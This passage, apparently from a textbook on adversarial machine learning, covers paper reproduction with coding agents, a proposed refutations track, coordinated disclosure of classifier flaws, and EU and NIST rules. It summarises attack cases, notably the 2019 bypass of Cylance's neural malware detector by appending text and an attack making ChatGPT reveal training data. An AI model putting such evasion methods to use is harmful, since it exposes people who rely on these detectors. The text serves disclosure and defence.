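A much larger exercise covered machine learning in general. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to try to reproduce the conference's papers with their coding agents between 15 July and 2 August 2026. Abid reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge rated at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and at least one as falsified or contested in 23%. It counted 266 papers as fully reproduced.

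Hugging Face offered the first 750 applicants $20 each in computing credit. That is at most $15,000, or about $7 per paper examined, although participants also contributed their own time and agents. The 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues took an estimated eight person-years for 744 papers. The ICML exercise was less reliable, however. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 of its papers, so a person should look more closely at a single agent's "falsified" claim before anyone cites it as a correction.

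### A conference track for refutations

If checking gets easier, researchers will have more corrections to publish. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) proposes giving corrections a recognised place at the main conferences. It argues that flawed papers which win acceptance or prizes encourage others to do less rigorous work and waste the time of researchers who build on them. One of its examples is a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 and that other researchers later contested.

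Research on adversarial examples especially needs such a track. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics don't usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. A false claim about one defence can therefore go uncorrected until someone has broken enough others to fill a paper.

There are reasonable objections to such a track. Rewarding fault-finding may attract people who pick easy targets or settle scores. The track would also need expert reviewers, and the reviewers who accepted Sabre missed signs that a published checklist describes. Refutations can also be wrong. A rerun may fail because of a missing library or a badly chosen setting, and the 242 conflicting results at ICML suggest that this happens often.

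The risk of a wrong refutation is smaller for adversarial examples than for most other subjects, because a critic can submit the altered inputs and a reviewer can run the original model on them and measure the changes. A conference could start with refutations of that kind and print the original authors' reply beside each one, as Carlini did. If a critic reports only that the code didn't reproduce the result, the conference should ask for more, such as a second independent attempt and evidence that the critic asked the authors for help.

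## Informing makers, users and authorities

Carlini's attack on Sabre corrected what other researchers believed about a published defence. If a researcher fools a malware detector that people already rely on, the finding can also help criminals, so it matters who hears about it first. Software security has had a routine for disclosing such findings for about 30 years, but it only partly suits classifiers.

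### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability reports it privately to the maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. In an example from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), researchers at Google found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. They told OpenAI, waited the standard 90 days and then published.

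The private period lets users get the repair before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Following the process also shows that the finder acted in good faith, which helps avoid legal disputes. If several makers are affected, or one doesn't answer, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can step in. Many flaws also get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same number.

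Security conferences expect authors to follow this routine. In its calls for papers up to 2025, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asked authors who had found a vulnerability in a deployed system to explain what they had done about it. The organisers considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication adequate. These terms can change from year to year.

### Why classifiers fit the routine badly

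Everyone expects a classifier to make some mistakes. As Cattell and colleagues point out, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a small update of the training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter, so the finder has to show a method and how often it works.

A classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples may have no complete fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but the maker of a classifier may have to retrain it, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. The new version will probably have adversarial examples of its own.

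The weakness may also belong to a whole class of models. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked what would change if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers, and considered flaws in both learning algorithms and individual trained models. Both worked at CERT/CC, which had published a note, VU#425163, on 19 March 2020 that classed the misclassification of crafted inputs as a vulnerability of neural networks trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the algorithm usually used to train these networks, adjusts their parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

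CERT/CC wrote in a note that an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it. In the cases it knew of, this took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. It notified no makers because the note described no particular product. It knew of no practical solution, but recommended adversarial training, tests against known attacks and other layers of protection around the classifier. It warned that preprocessing the inputs or hiding the gradient doesn't work against an attacker who knows about it.

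The evidence supports warning people to expect a neural network to have adversarial examples unless someone has proved otherwise for the inputs in question. The note's formal definition goes too far. Read literally, it lets an attacker give an input any label within any budget, however small, which can't hold for every image because certified networks provably keep the correct label on some images within a stated budget. Gradient descent isn't the root of the problem either, because Goodfellow and colleagues also found adversarial examples for nearest neighbour, which doesn't use it.

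Because of transfer, one altered input may fool several products. If the finder tells only one maker, the other makers' customers remain exposed. They may be worse off once that maker announces its repair, because attackers can learn from the announcement what to try on the other products.

### The Cylance malware detector

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found that adding certain text to a malicious program, without changing what the program did, usually made the network accept it. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a statement by BlackBerry (2019) and CISA's alert *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) show who learned of this and when.

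| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Skylight published its findings. Cylance learned of them the same day as its customers and any attackers who were reading. |
| 21 July | Cylance announced a repair for the part of its service that ran online and promised an update for customers' computers within days. |
| 1 August | CERT/CC published a note with advice for users and for developers of other security products. |
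| 2 August | CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, passed the note on to the public. |

Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, pointed out that most researchers would have told Cylance before publishing, partly to avoid the suspicion that they hoped to profit from a fall in the share price. Skylight withheld some details to prevent abuse, according to SecurityWeek, but customers had no fix for about three days. A few days' private notice might have spared them this wait, although Cylance might not have worked so fast without the publicity.

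Skylight reported that the method worked on over 83% of 384 malicious files, while Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests. Even at Cylance's rate, an attacker with five malicious programs has a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if each program's chance is independent.

They also disagreed about how much the method broke. BlackBerry denied that it was a "universal bypass" and called it a way around one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Part of the dispute seems to be about the difference between a model and a product, which also mattered in the tests on cars.

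BlackBerry added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance then told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop attacks that used Skylight's text, but thought that the remaining features almost certainly allowed similar ones. It based this on experience with neural networks in other fields, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes them harder to manipulate. Its advice to keep other protections in place was still sensible, because following it would cause users little inconvenience even if the patch worked better than expected.

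CERT/CC also thought that Skylight's way of finding the important features would probably work on other security products. Its note lists only Cylance as affected, so other makers may have had to learn of the risk from the public note or the press.

Both CERT/CC notes show a severity score of 0, but every component of the score is blank, so the zero means only that nobody scored the flaw. A hurried reader could take it to mean "harmless".

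### Whether to publish a working example

A working example is an input that fools the product, or a program that makes such inputs. Without one, outsiders can't confirm the finding or check a fix, and the maker can more easily dismiss the report. Cattell and colleagues note that when a software maker rejects a report, the finder can only go public, and a demonstration is hard to ignore. Users also need convincing evidence before they pay for extra protection.

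The objection to publishing an adversarial example is that attackers can copy it. With ordinary software, this danger shrinks as users install the patch, but an adversarial example may keep working against other products, and a slight variation may get past the patch.

A published example helps attackers to the extent that it saves them work. A photograph altered to fool a public research network saves them almost none, because free software already makes such pictures. A tool that hides any malicious program from a malware detector in use could save them a great deal. The researcher can give such a tool to the detector's maker and a coordinator, publish the success rate and the general method, and demonstrate the attack on a research model. Readers then can't check the result for the detector themselves, so someone independent should repeat the test and report the outcome under their own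 name.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Cattell and colleagues propose a version of coordinated disclosure for machine learning. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The maker would have to publish that intent and scope in a document called a model card. In the card for a malware detector, the maker might promise that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious programs and flag no more than 0.1% of harmless ones. The card would also list known weaknesses that the maker doesn't expect to repair within a year.

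With such a card, a method that gets half of all malicious programs through counts as a flaw, while a single missed program is an ordinary error. The finder would fill in a standard form that describes the behaviour, explains how it contradicts the card, and includes a table of inputs and outputs. If the maker rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could also examine the maker's confidential data. The maker would keep testing later versions on the accepted examples, in case the flaw came back.

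The main weakness is that the maker writes the card, and a card that excludes all adversarial examples leaves little to report. Cattell and colleagues would automatically bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, but this wouldn't by itself bring back excluded attacks.

Makers may also be too quick to exclude adversarial examples. Cattell and colleagues write that simple techniques such as JPEG compression can defeat them, but Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack broke a JPEG-based defence almost completely.

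Even a researcher who has found a clear flaw may not know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The systems required between 4 and about 20 answers, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Recipients said they needed to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, but only two systems included that question. There was little sign that AI companies shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

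FLARE-AI is an attempt at a common form. It uses a broad definition of a flaw, which draws on a 2025 paper also led by Longpre. Finders must answer six questions and may be asked up to 30, depending on the case. They get one machine-readable report, which they can send to several makers, coordinators and databases at once. By default the system keeps no copy, so it doesn't create a central store of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal.

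*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a way to reach makers whom the finder doesn't know about. Coordination centres would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to tags such as the name of a model. For classifiers, a tag naming the pretrained network inside a product would be especially useful, because products built on the same network are likely to share weaknesses.

Testing may break a product's terms of use, and the maker might close the tester's account or sue, even if the tester reports the flaw on a good form. Both *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and Longpre and colleagues therefore call for safe harbours, which are promises not to act against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Each promise binds only the maker that gives it, so a researcher who tests products from several makers needs to check each maker's policy.

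Nobody has yet shown that a common form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions of such a form on real flaws the researchers had found, but left a comparison with existing systems to future work.

### What EU law requires of suppliers

Some suppliers will soon have to publish test results before anyone reports a flaw. The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, or systems that are products or safety parts of products under certain EU safety laws. Many classifiers, including ordinary spam filters, fall into neither category.

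The European Commission's *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect them. A supplier of a high-risk face recogniser must therefore report robustness and cybersecurity as well as accuracy.

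The EU AI Act uses "robustness" differently from researchers. In Article 15, the word covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. A supplier could therefore report good robustness in the legal sense without running any adversarial attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is an attempt to connect the legal and technical terms.

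Article 15 requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that use adversarial examples, but only "where appropriate". It doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or a perturbation budget.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to the product group. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged face recogniser from 2026 whose supplier never had to meet Articles 13 and 15.

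Standards are meant to fill in what the Act leaves open. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A supplier who follows a standard officially recognised under the Act is presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had recognised the first such standard, which covers quality management. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed the standards on cybersecurity and on evaluating computer vision as under development.

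The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the standard's publication date. The draft has sections on choosing relevant attacks, what the attacker knows and criteria for passing, so it calls on suppliers to provide much of what a threat model contains. It also states that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

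The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation. The Act's wording, inputs designed to cause a mistake, is broader and would include static that a classifier labels a lion. The draft covers other attacks under "model evasion", but a supplier who tested only small changes could still misread the draft as saying that this is enough. Such problems may remain after the comment period. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive consultation, with comments left for the next version.

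In the United States, NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is guidance without legal force. It calls attacks with adversarial examples "evasion attacks" and separates them from poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns, and from attacks on privacy. Authors can use these terms to specify which attacks a test covered. NIST treats adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal proofs as the main defences against evasion, and describes how they reduce accuracy or increase computing time. It warns that organisations may have to trade robustness against accuracy and fairness, so a supplier should report a defence's effects on accuracy, fairness and computing time along with the attacks it prevents.

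### What to do after fooling a deployed classifier

1. Save the exact input, the output, the date and the product version, and repeat the test. Run the unaltered input too, to show that the change caused the error.
2. Find out whether it is a method or a single mistake. If altered inputs fool the product no more often than ordinary ones do, send the maker an ordinary error report and stop there.
3. Read the maker's disclosure policy before testing further, and stay within its rules. If there is no policy, get legal advice or ask a coordinator.
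4. Consider who could be harmed and how soon. If someone could be injured, or attackers already use the method, tell the maker and the responsible authority the same day and suggest a temporary safeguard, such as a human check.
5. Check whether other products share the weakness, where their rules allow it. If they do, or if this seems likely, involve a coordinator. If the attack works only on a research model and reveals nothing new about any product, there may be nobody to notify.
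6. Send a private report with the threat model, the success rate, the number of attempts, sample inputs and the likely harm. Include a proposed publication date.
7. Start from 90 days. Shorten the period if attackers are using the method, and extend it if the maker has a dated plan for protecting users. Don't wait for a perfect repair, which may never come.
8. Attack the repaired version with a method designed for it, and report that result separately.
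9. If the maker rejects the report or doesn't answer, go to a coordinator. Publish on the stated date unless the coordinator gives a good reason to wait.
10. Tell users which versions are affected, how often the attack worked and what they can do, and give the date on which each party learned of it. Hold back the working example for as long as it would let unskilled attackers through.
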